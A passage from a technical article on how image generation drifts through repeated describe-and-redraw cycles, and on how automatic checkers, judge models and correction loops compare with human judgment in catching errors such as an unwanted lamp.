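| Distance from the start | Rises, then levels off once the output is unrelated to the start | Also rises and levels off, unless the start was already a common scene |
| Repeated runs from one start | End in different places | End in the same few kinds of scene |
| Runs from different starts | End no more alike than they began | Become more alike |
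| Direction of changes | None in particular | Toward the usual color, number or setting |
| Rare scenes | Change about as fast as common ones | Change faster than common ones |

The pull doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, explain this with a result from research on human memory. Suppose a model sees a picture $x$, infers the scene $s$ behind it with probability $p(s \mid x)$, and then draws a picture of that scene with probability $p(x \mid s)$. Let $p(s)$ be how common the model expects each scene to be. If the scenes in many parallel chains already occur with these frequencies, another cycle won't change them:

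$$\int p(s' \mid x)\left[\int p(x \mid s)\,p(s)\,ds\right]dx = \int p(s' \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx = p(s').$$

As long as a chain can get from any scene to any other, it approaches these frequencies from every starting point. So a model that always makes the most sensible inference from ambiguous evidence will end up reproducing its own expectations. The same is true when text comes between the pictures, if the describer and the generator have the same expectations. If they don't, the final mix of scenes can differ.

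The theory predicts that a chain will keep moving among common scenes rather than stop at one. That fits the sudden changes of motif in the longest runs, although real models don't follow the theory's assumptions exactly. A describing model run at low temperature nearly always picks its most likely words, which should make the results less varied than the theory predicts.

Losing all trace of the starting picture is compatible with both explanations. Suppose each cycle adds a lamp to a desk without one with probability $a$, and removes a lamp from a desk with one with probability $b$. Starting from a desk without a lamp, the chance that there is a lamp after $n$ cycles is

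$$P_n = \frac{a}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right].$$

If errors are equally likely to add or remove a lamp, with $a = b = 0.125$, half of the desks eventually have one. If errors are more likely to add a lamp than to remove one, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, 80% do. In both cases the influence of the first picture shrinks by a quarter with every cycle, and about 6% of it remains after ten. An experimenter therefore has to look at where chains end up to tell the explanations apart.

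### What the evidence favors

The leveling off that Hintze and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence of a pull. Their starting texts were about 0.90 apart on average, and the final distance between the first and last texts was 0.85 to 0.87, so the last text was almost as unrelated to the first as two starting texts were to each other. A random walk through possible scenes could level off similarly.

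In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) similarly take it as a sign that a loop has settled when both the change per step and the distance from the start stop growing. But different runs can settle in different regions, as happened when they repeatedly converted pictures between horses and zebras. They didn't test loops with captions.

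The recurring lighthouses and cathedrals are better evidence, because random errors would rarely produce the same few scenes from 100 unrelated texts. A more direct test would track whether runs grow more alike over time. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) did this for a language model repeatedly trained on its own output. A measure of the difference between runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten rounds. That experiment concerned retraining, but the same measurement would work for chains of captions and pictures.

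Kumar and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the two explanations. They had people and GPT-4 pass patterns of red and white squares on a 7×7 grid along chains, each starting from a random pattern. In half of the chains, words replaced the grid at every other step. There are $2^{49}$ (about 563 trillion) possible patterns, so random errors would almost never produce the same one twice. Yet the chains with words often arrived at patterns that are easy to name, such as stripes, squares and checkerboards. Words had a larger effect on people than on GPT-4, whose patterns were easy to describe even without a verbal step. This is strong evidence of a pull toward easily described patterns, but the setting was very simple and a single model did both the describing and the redrawing.

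Changes in realistic pictures also seem to be biased in a particular direction. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-NeXT describe the activity or emotion of each person in a set of photographs, then had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draw the descriptions. The descriptions rarely mentioned age, gender or ethnicity, so the generator had to fill them in. The people in the new pictures tended to look younger, and in the tests on emotions more of them looked female. Unbiased errors wouldn't produce a consistent shift toward youth. However, a LLaVA model also labelled the demographics of the people in the generated pictures, so its own biases may have affected the size of the shift.

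Zhao and colleagues found that many of the same pairs of concepts were fragile in systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen, with correlations of about 0.5 between systems. Overlap in their training images could explain this, but some pairs may be harder to draw whatever the training data.

On balance, random errors alone can't account for these results. They probably still matter, because when a caption omits the notebook, the generator fills the gap with something typical. There is less evidence that the pull comes from common training images. Hintze blames bias in the datasets, according to Scimex, but his paper leaves the decisive experiment to future work, which is to change the training data and check whether the motifs change with it. The instruction to be vivid and artistic could also have produced some of the motifs.

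### What the first few cycles do

Few products run 100 cycles without a person looking at the result. In a text-only chain that describes its latest picture before every new request, each request adds one cycle, so the first five or so cycles matter most.

Losses are already substantial by then. Most pairs broke at least once in the five-round tests of ChatGPT's former components. One chain shown by Mollah and colleagues began with a suitcase to the left of a banana and had no convincing suitcase by generation 5, which was only the third picture because they count each conversion as a generation. Stopping early doesn't necessarily avoid the damage, since Dogan and colleagues found demographic shifts after the single cycle in their main experiment. They ran only one because further cycles had changed little in preliminary runs.

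Products that edit the previous picture directly don't rely on a caption, but they may still use only the latest output. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a four-turn session in which a model enlarged a cat and then added a mouse. When the user asked for the cat's original size, the model made it bigger again and the mouse vanished. The latest picture contained no record of the original size, so the model would have needed the first picture as well.

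The rates in these studies come from old models. SDXL, DALL-E 3 and LLaVA 1.5 date from 2023, and Dogan and colleagues' experiment of January 2026 used models from 2024. Zhao and colleagues tried GPT-4o's own image generation on a few examples. In one, a dog on a television became a dog in a picture frame and stayed that way over further rounds. None of these experiments included an image model from 2026, so they don't show how quickly current ones drift. Better captions and generators that follow prompts more closely should slow the drift, but newer captioning models will still leave out some details, which the generator will have to fill in.

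## Why the components have trouble checking each other's output

One component could inspect another's output and reject errors, such as an unwanted lamp in a generated picture, before the user sees them. To do this, the inspecting component needs the picture, the ability to perceive the relevant details in it, and knowledge of what the user wanted, any of which can be missing.

### What a checker needs

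In the text-only chain, the language model doesn't receive the finished picture. The orchestrator can fix this by sending the picture to a model that accepts images. Sending the describer's caption to the language model helps less, because the caption may leave out details, such as a lamp.

A checker that receives the picture may still misread it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* with ViVerBench, a set of 3,594 true-or-false questions, many of which ask whether a picture matches a description. Half of the correct answers are "false", so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last column, a model that answered "false" also had to explain correctly what was wrong.

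| Task | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 93.8 | 54.0 | 69.6 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| Attributes | 94.0 | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| Spatial relations | 98.8 | 53.8 | 72.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Counting | 91.8 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 58.2 |
| All 16 tasks | 93.2 | 64.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 68.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on counting fell by almost 12 points when its explanation also had to be right. It often rejected a wrong picture for the wrong reason, and such a rejection is enough to keep the picture from the user but not to get it fixed. Experts made many of the mismatched examples through small, deliberate changes to matching pictures and prompts, so everyday mistakes may be easier to spot. People weren't better at every task; on questions about LaTeX, a typesetting language, they scored 70.6% and the best model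 scored 92.2%.

Even a checker that detects every detail of an output may lack the information to decide what counts as an error, such as whether the missing notebook matters to this user. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a test of models that judge other models' output, states a criterion for every pair of responses. The judge has to pick the better response under that criterion, so the right choice can change with the criterion even when the responses stay the same.

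An orchestrator can make this problem worse by giving the checker the rewritten prompt instead of the user's message. If the rewrite asks for a candle that the user never mentioned, even a checker that identifies objects accurately will approve an image with a candle in it.

### When the output alone is enough

In a system of separate models, a component that checks another's output can't access that component's internal state. Some services return the probabilities of the words a model produced, but these reveal little about how the model arrived at those words.

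For many requests, a checker doesn't need to know how the generator produced the output. If the user asked for a red mug to the left of the laptop and no lamp, any picture with that arrangement meets those requirements. Inspecting the output is enough when every requirement is visible in it and the checker has whatever it needs for comparison. Checking that a picture still shows the user's desk requires the original photograph, and checking a caption requires the picture it describes.

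A developer can't tell from an image alone why the generator failed or whether it will get the next request right. If a prompt asks for a mug on the left, for example, the generator may put it there only by chance. To find out, the developer has to run further tests, such as swapping "left" and "right" in the prompt.

### Comparing vectors: CLIPScore

CLIPScore is one of the simplest automatic checks. CLIP's encoders turn the picture and the text into vectors, $v_x$ and $v_t$, and the score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and the result multiplied by a constant $w$:

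$$\text{CLIPScore} = w \cdot \max\big(\cos(v_x, v_t),\, 0\big).$$

For the desk request, the score would probably fall if the picture showed a beach. It would hardly change if the mug were on the wrong side, because CLIP's summary vectors barely encode left and right. A picture with a lamp might even score higher, because the prompt contains the word "lamp". The score also doesn't measure whether this is still the user's desk, because the comparison doesn't use the photograph.

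Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem, the "modality gap", in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*. Models trained like CLIP tend to place pictures and texts in separate regions of their vector space, which makes comparisons between the two less reliable. The researchers therefore check a caption by having an image generator draw it and comparing the result with the original picture in pixels, overall content, and the identity and position of objects.

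In one set of expert ratings, their method's rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.556, compared with 0.512 for CLIPScore. The method also learned from human ratings how to combine its measurements, which may explain part of this modest gain. When used in a chain, the method can give a caption credit for a detail it omitted, such as an ordinary notebook that the generator added anyway.

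### Detecting objects: GenEval

GenEval uses an object detector trained on COCO images to draw a box around each object it finds. To identify an object's color, GenEval masks the background, and CLIP then classifies the color. GenEval calculates the objects' relative positions from the box coordinates.

This works for part of the desk request. The detector can find a laptop and a cup, CLIP can check that the cup is red, and the program can compare the two boxes to see whether the cup is on the left. But COCO has no category for lamps, so the detector can't confirm that the lamp is gone. The program can also misjudge positions when boxes overlap. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suitcase under a table, which the program would probably reject because the box around the table covers much of the suitcase.

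When GenEval came out in 2023, its verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the human judges were unanimous. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 new human judgments to test whether this still held. The table shows the percentage of pictures each method accepted when generators received the original short prompts.

| Image generator | GenEval | People |
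|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval was accurate for the generators that existed when it was designed, but it now rejects many good pictures. It also ranks BAGEL above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, although people scored Gemini five points higher. Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift* and attribute it to changes in what generated pictures look like. For example, dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. When a generator drew one differently, GenEval's detector labelled it a bench.

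Most of GenEval's rejections of pictures from the best generators now seem to be mistakes. It rejected 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, while people rejected only 6.9%. Even if GenEval rejected every picture that people did, roughly 72% of its rejections were wrong. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for controlling image generators, reports a similar result. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had rejected and found that 190 (84%) met the request. GPT-5.5 may itself be too lenient, but the human judgments make its result believable.

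### Asking questions: TIFA and VQAScore

TIFA turns the prompt into questions. As Hu (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Interactive Intelligence*, describes it, a language model extracts the elements of the prompt and writes questions about each, with the expected answers. A second model filters out bad questions. A model that answers questions about pictures, called a VQA model (for "visual question answering"), then receives the generated picture. If $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat a_i$ the VQA model's answer, the score is the share that match:

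$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i].$$

For the desk, the questions might be "Is there a laptop?", "What color is the mug?", "Is the mug to the left of the laptop?" and "Is there a lamp?". A picture that is correct except for the missing lamp scores 0.75, although the user would reject it. TIFA's advantage is that a developer can see which question failed. But it depends on the language model generating questions about everything that matters, and the model can miss more details when the prompt is long.

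VQAScore is the probability that a visual question answering (VQA) model answers "Yes" to the question "Does this image show {prompt}?" The question includes the whole prompt, so no requirement is skipped, and the probability reflects the model's uncertainty. But a prompt that specifies a mug, its position and a lamp gets only one score, so a low score doesn't show which requirements the image failed to meet.

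Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas in Soft-TIFA. It uses templates to write one question for each object, attribute and relation in the prompt, then averages the probabilities that a VQA model gives to the correct answers. Their preferred version takes the geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when a single value is low. If three correct answers get a probability of 0.95 and a fourth gets 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.54. With nine answers at 0.95 and one at 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.76. The longer the prompt, the easier it is to reach a fixed passing score with one requirement unmet, so a developer who needs every requirement met should also look at the lowest probability.

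In a comparison that used the same VQA model, Qwen3-VL, for all three methods, Soft-TIFA had a 94.5% chance of scoring a correct picture above a wrong one, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. However, VQAScore became less accurate on pictures from generators released after its VQA model. Soft-TIFA was less affected, perhaps because the answer to a simple question about one object depends less on the look of the whole picture.

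All these checks start from a text, so they can't detect anything missing from it. If the language model drops "no lamp" from the prompt and the checker uses that prompt, it won't flag a lamp in the picture. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each picture with the original prompt, even when the generator received a rewritten one. A product can compare the picture with the user's messages in the same way, but it also has to give the checker the photograph.

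### How judge models compare with people

A *judge model* scores or approves another model's output. Developers increasingly use a general model that takes images as input as the judge, and give it written instructions on what to look for. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each picture against up to ten listed requirements and give a yes-or-no verdict and a reason for each.

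*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison of judge models with human ratings. For each of several tasks, the researchers collected 1,000 pairs of responses and had three people decide which response in each pair was better. The judge models then chose between the same responses, seeing each pair in both orders because some judges favor whichever response comes first. Random guessing would match the human choice about 50% of the time.

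| Judge | New pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 90% | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% | – |
| CLIPScore | 51.0% | – |

CLIPScore was barely better than a coin toss. GPT-4o wasn't much better, and many benchmarks had relied on it as their judge.

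The gap between people and models is somewhat exaggerated because of how Hu and colleagues selected the pairs. They removed pairs on which people disagreed, which raises the human figure, and pairs that nearly all of nine judge models decided the same way, which lowers the models' figures. This selection helps explain why VQAScore looks so much worse here than in *GenEval 2*. VQAScore also ran on an older VQA model here and had to predict which picture people preferred overall, not just which one matched the prompt. The newest judges in the table date from late 2025, and their successors probably do better.

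Judges agreed with people less often on pairs from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 79.7% on pairs from different generators but only 70.4% on pairs from the same one. The lower figure matters more for a product that draws several candidates with one generator and shows the best. Even so, when GPT-5 picked the best of eight pictures by FLUX, the model's score on another benchmark rose from 73% to 79%.

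### Shared blind spots and what gets accepted

A *shared blind spot* is an error that both the producing and the checking component tend to miss. If the image generator often draws four mugs instead of three and the checking model often miscounts mugs, the check will tend to miss the generator's most common mistakes.

Let $p$ be the share of pictures that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong pictures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of good pictures that it rejects by mistake. The share of *accepted* pictures that are wrong is then

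$$e = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 20 of every 100 pictures are wrong, and the judge catches 70% of them while rejecting 10% of the good ones. It accepts 6 wrong pictures and 72 good ones, so about 8% of the accepted pictures are wrong. If it catches only 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 14 of them and still accepts 72 good ones, so about 16% are wrong, barely better than the original 20%. Of the 14 pictures it rejects, 8 are good. If it catches only 10% of the wrong pictures, the same share as it rejects of the good ones, 20% of the accepted pictures are still wrong.

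A judge's average score can hide this problem. A judge might catch 70% of the errors in a benchmark that covers many generators, but only 30% of the errors that one particular generator makes. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* can't show the worst cases because it excludes pairs that nearly all judges decided the same way, including any that nearly all of them got wrong.

A judge's choice between two pictures doesn't measure its catch rate either, because it may be choosing the better of two bad pictures. ViVerBench's true-or-false questions come closer to measuring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy on them is 74.5%. If a judge were right that often about both good and wrong pictures, about 8% of the pictures it accepted in the example above would be wrong, and it would reject about a quarter of the good ones.

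A judge that reports its confidence can refer doubtful cases to a person, as *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) suggests. The confidence has to be *calibrated*, meaning that the judge is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Referral doesn't help when the judge misreads a picture with high confidence.

### Whether a judge from another family is independent

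Adding a second judge helps much less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose 20% of the generated pictures are wrong, and each judge rejects 70% of wrong pictures and 10% of good ones. With one judge, 7.7% of accepted pictures are wrong. Requiring approval from both judges lowers this to 2.7% if their mistakes are independent, but only to 6.9% if the second judge catches just 20% of the wrong pictures that the first one missed. In both cases, the share of good pictures discarded rises from 10% to 19%, assuming that the mistaken rejections are independent.

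Having the same model judge an output repeatedly improves accuracy only slightly. When Hu and colleagues took the majority vote of nine verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy across four tasks rose from 71.3% for a single verdict to 72.5%. If the verdicts had been independent, the majority would have been correct about 92% of the time, so the model evidently made much the same mistakes each time.

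Developers might therefore choose a judge from a different company or model family. This is sensible, but models with different names can have a lot in common:

- *Encoders.* Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev read prompts with CLIP, and GenEval checks colors with CLIP.
- *Base models.* Hu and colleagues tested judges called EditReward and UnifiedReward, and both are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training.
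- *Training data.* Wang and colleagues trained a judge that developers can run on their own computers. It started from a Qwen-based model and learned from about 300,000 samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, so it may have learned Gemini's mistakes. The 75,000 samples set aside for testing also came from Gemini, so a good result on them would show agreement with Gemini more than correctness.

Some evidence suggests that models also favor output from their own family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. All 12 then scored all the captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. A model might rate its own captions highly because they are good or because it scores all captions highly. To separate favoritism from these two causes, the researchers first adjusted for how high each judge's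 scores tended to be, then compared its score for a given model's captions with the other judges' scores for them.

Every model rated its own captions more favorably than this comparison predicted. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference score, 3.02, close to the maximum of slightly over 3 for 12 judges. The score measures how far a judge differs from the others, not how many points it added to its own captions. Koyama and colleagues suspect that a model gives high marks to wording it would probably produce itself. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that judges tended to favor their own responses.

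Some models also favored captions by related models. LLaVA-1.5 favored those by other LLaVA models, which the researchers tentatively attribute to reused connectors and overlapping training data. But model family did not reliably predict which captions a judge would favor. DeepSeek-VL2 favored GPT-4o's captions, and InternVL2.5-8B favored those of one LLaVA model but marked down those of another. A weighted combination of several judges reduced the bias.

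These results are about text and may not carry over to pictures, because a judge model can recognize its own writing style in a caption but usually hasn't drawn the picture it examines. In *UniGenBench++*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an OpenAI model its highest score for short English prompts (95.8%), ahead of Google's own Nano Banana Pro (92.7%). The scores show no sign of strong favoritism toward Google, but they don't rule out some bias, since the true gap might be larger.

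Favoritism is also a separate problem from missing the same errors, which has less direct evidence. *AMVICC* found that models that describe images and models that generate them are both weak at counting, which is the strongest hint of shared errors in systems that make pictures. A developer can measure the overlap between two judges by having both examine, for example, 300 wrong pictures from the product's own generator. If each judge misses 30% and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 27 of the same pictures. If both miss 80 of the same pictures, the second judge adds very little, even if a different company made it.

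### Safeguards that examine only one part

The same reasoning applies to safeguards against unacceptable content. A filter that examines only the prompt can't detect what the generator adds, and one that examines only the picture may not have the user's request or the text that will accompany the picture. An ordinary portrait and an ordinary sentence can each pass but make a false accusation together. Separate scores don't solve this problem either. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) rates pictures for safety and for how well they match the prompt, and a picture can do well on one and badly on the other. Approval by one component therefore shows only that the part it examined passed that component's test. To judge the combined output, a component or person has to receive the request, the picture and the accompanying text together.

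## Whether inspecting and redrawing corrects the errors

A checker that finds a lamp in the new picture can send the picture back instead of just rejecting it. In a *correction loop*, a system generates an image, inspects it and revises it until it meets a stopping rule. A loop for the desk request might run like this:

1. Generate a picture from the request.
2. Compare the picture with the request and with the user's photograph.
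3. If nothing important differs, or no attempts remain, stop and return a picture.
4. Otherwise, state the difference as an instruction, such as "Remove the lamp behind the laptop."
5. Revise the picture and go back to step 2.

To correct an image that wrongly includes a lamp, the checking model has to detect the lamp and describe the problem in words the generator can act on. The generator then has to remove the lamp without moving a correctly placed mug. The system also has to detect when to stop, because each further edit might damage something that was already right.

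Each round of a correction loop has access to the original request or picture, so a detail lost in one round can be restored in the next. In the cycles of describing and redrawing, each step receives only the latest output.

### The Image Reconstruction Game

*The Image Reconstruction Game* tests such loops without a person. A describer writes a description of a target picture, and an image generator draws from the description without receiving the target. The describer then compares the drawing with the target and either writes a correction or replies that it is done. On later turns, the generator receives its previous picture and all the describer's messages so far. A game ends when the describer is done, after ten turns, or when a model breaks the format rules.

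The 140 targets cover bar graphs, line graphs, pie charts, graphs of functions, geometry diagrams, simple shapes and photographs, with ten easy and ten hard examples of each. The researchers paired two describers with two generators and limited each message to 200 tokens (pieces of words). Three judge models rated how similar the final picture was to the target on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Describer | Image generator | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge | Qwen3-VL as judge |
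|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.69 | 6.66 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3-VL | Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana | 7.02 | 6.94 | 7.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.09 | 6.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana | 8.09 | 7.68 | 8.29 |

The researchers conclude that the describer matters most for quality, but the scores support this only weakly. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, changing either the describer or the generator changes the score by about 0.7 points on average. With Claude, the only judge that wasn't also a describer, changing the generator makes a larger difference (0.6 points) than changing the describer (0.4). Under every judge, one describer-generator pair did much better than the other three, which suggests that good corrections help most when the generator can carry them out.

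The describers differed in how they wrote corrections. GPT-5.2 referred to labels and gave coordinates, while Qwen3-VL wrote mostly about color and shape and almost never used numbers. Graphs of functions and geometry diagrams were the hardest targets, probably because small differences in a curve or an angle are hard to see and describe.

### Whether more turns helped

The researchers measured the effect of the corrections by comparing the score of the last picture with that of the first. The table combines the three judges' scores and gives percentages of games. A dash marks a share close to zero.

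| Pair | Tokens per message | Improved | Unchanged | Got worse | Only one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini | 200 | 30 | 41 | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image | 200 | 18 | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image | 50 | 43 | 34 | 21 | – |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image | 10 | 64 | 25 | 10 | – |

With GPT-5.2 writing the corrections, Gemini's pictures improved three times as often as they got worse. GPT-Image's pictures got worse in about a third of the games. Whether further turns were worthwhile therefore depended largely on the generator. When Qwen3-VL was the describer, most games ended after a single picture (61% with Gemini and 76% with GPT-Image), although the scores left plenty of room for improvement.

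The loop improved its first picture more when messages were shorter. With only 10 tokens, the first picture was sparse, so corrections could add a lot. With 200 tokens, the first picture was already detailed, so there was less to fix and corrections could do more damage. The final pictures were still best with 200 tokens, so a developer who looks only at how much a loop improves its first picture could choose the worst of the three settings.

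The evidence that GPT-Image's pictures got worse is mixed. The paper's main text reports that extra turns made them worse, but its appendix describes steady improvement for both pairs with GPT-5.2. For functions, geometry and line graphs, the GPT-Image pair's last picture usually scored higher on LipSim, an automatic measure of visual similarity. The researchers also couldn't fix the random seed, so some changes between turns happened by chance.

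### How well the judges matched people

Three people rated the games played by GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image. They scored the pictures for similarity and chose whether the first or the last was closer to the target. The table shows how well each judge model agreed with the raters, and how well pairs of raters agreed with each other on average.

| | Correlation of scores ($r$) | Same choice of first or last | Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) |
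|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and people | 0.56 | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Claude and people | 0.51 | 54.9% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL and people | 0.41 | 48.9% | −0.01 |
| Two people | 0.48 | 65.2% | 0.29 |

The correlation $r$ is 1 if one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one set that this relationship accounts for, so an $r$ of 0.56 means about 31%. A high correlation doesn't rule out leniency, because a judge that added two points to every human score would still have an $r$ of 1. All three judges were more lenient than people on average. For hard geometry diagrams, people gave an average score of 4.4, and the judges' averages were between 5.7 and 6.6.

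Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With two choices, chance agreement is about 50%, so GPT-5.2's 60.9% agreement is $(0.609 - 0.5)/0.5 \approx 0.22$ after correcting for chance. Qwen3-VL did no better than chance.

In nearly four games out of ten, GPT-5.2 would have kept a different picture from the one a person chose. This is a serious problem for a loop that has to decide whether its latest revision was an improvement. However, people often disagreed with each other too, and GPT-5.2's kappa is not far below theirs. Many of the first and last pictures were probably about equally good, in which case choosing the wrong one matters little.

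The study has other limits. The researchers collected human ratings for only one of the four pairs, and the raters were also authors on the paper. Each category has only ten pictures at each level of difficulty. GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage, because it helped create the artificial targets, which make up six of the seven categories, before describing them and judging the results.

### Loops that revise their pictures

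Early loops revised the prompt. In *Idea2Img* (2023), GPT-4V identified what was wrong with a draft image, rewrote the prompt and chose among the new drafts. Redrawing from a new prompt may also change parts of the image that did not need correcting.

More recent systems feed back more than a new prompt. Reflect-DiT, described in the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), gives the generator written feedback and its earlier pictures. *CountLoop* (2025), a system for drawing large numbers of objects, revises a layout plan until the count is right. It counts with an object detector instead of the model that writes the feedback, which is sensible because such models count badly.

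*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of revising pictures with simply drawing more of them. In its system, a model called the critic inspects each picture and chooses whether to stop, edit that picture, edit the previous one, or start again. Unless it stops, it also writes an instruction for the next attempt. A *verifier* scores the pictures so the system can keep the best one. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both critic and verifier.

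The researchers compared the loop with a simpler method that drew independent pictures and let the verifier choose one. Both methods had the same number of calls to the image models. The table shows how often Qwen-Image met every requirement in prompts that combined five to seven concepts, taken from the ConceptMix benchmark.

| Calls to the image models | Independent pictures | Successive revisions |
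|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 52.1% | 69.2% |

Eight revisions did better than 16 independent pictures, probably because a model drawing a new picture from a prompt with seven concepts has to get all seven right at once. If five are already right, a revision can keep those and change only the other two. The advantage also depended on the kind of requirement. On another benchmark, combining revising and redrawing raised Qwen-Image's score for three-dimensional positions from 63.1 to 76.9, but its score for color stayed at 92.6.

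The gain varied between image models. On prompts with seven concepts, the mixed method beat independent pictures by 16.9 percentage points with Qwen-Image, 10.6 with GPT-Image-1 and 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. These models came out in 2025, and any later generator that makes fewer errors on the first attempt will leave fewer for a loop to fix.

The budget doesn't count calls to the critic, so the comparison somewhat favors revising. A service can also draw 16 independent pictures at once, while each revision has to wait for the previous one.

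Language models gave the benchmark scores, so the researchers also asked people to compare pictures for 150 prompts. People preferred the loop's picture 58.7% of the time. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly range from about 51% to 67%, so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

People also judged the results of a test similar to the request to remove the lamp, in which the system had to clear a scene one object at a time. A scene counted as solved only if every step was right. The loop solved 43 of 56 scenes, while choosing among four independent edits at each step solved 36. In one scene, the editor removed a small ladder but left its shadow. The critic detected the shadow, and the next instruction was to remove "the ladder and the shadow it casts".

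### Which part of the loop fails

If an unwanted lamp is still there after a revision, the critic may have missed it or the editor may have failed to remove it. *LEDGE* (2026) separates these causes by giving the editor perfect instructions, compiled from the benchmark's list of requirements. The editor repaired far more pictures with these than with instructions from an ordinary critic. But 61% of the faulty pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 68% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, were still wrong, so improving the critic alone would have fixed fewer than half of them. The editor did worst on object counts and positions.

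That seems to conflict with the large gains on position that Jaiswal and colleagues found. Their loop allowed up to 16 attempts and used different editing models, either of which could explain the difference.

Critics also help by not requesting changes to pictures that are already correct. In *LEDGE*'s tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave the ordinary critic its advantage over one generic instruction, which repaired more of the faulty pictures.

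To see why this matters, let $g$ be the share of pictures that are correct before a round of revision, $r$ the share of wrong pictures that the round repairs, and $b$ the share of correct pictures that it breaks. Afterward, the share of correct pictures is

$$g' = g(1-b) + (1-g)\,r.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 pictures are correct, and each round repairs 40% of the wrong ones and breaks 10% of the correct ones. Each round then repairs 8 pictures and breaks 8, so the total stays at 80 however often the loop runs. If the critic flags few correct pictures and each round breaks only 1% of them, the first round raises the total to about 87. *LEDGE* recommends that developers report repairs and new errors separately, because an average can hide both.

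### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on the number of attempts. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) combines this with training that rewards the model for leaving a prompt unchanged, so unnecessary rounds do less harm. A limit doesn't prevent a critic from stopping too early, as Qwen3-VL seems to have done in the reconstruction game.

Returns also diminish. In tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, two parallel chains of eight steps did about as well as a single chain of 16 (69.6% and 69.2%). In a smaller test, removing the options to go back or start again lowered the share of solved prompts only slightly, from 69.7% to 67.3%. Replacing the critic with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share to 74.0%.

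A system can protect against harmful late edits by returning the best picture it has made, which may not be the last one. How well this works depends on how reliably the judge picks the best picture.

### Drawing again until a judge accepts

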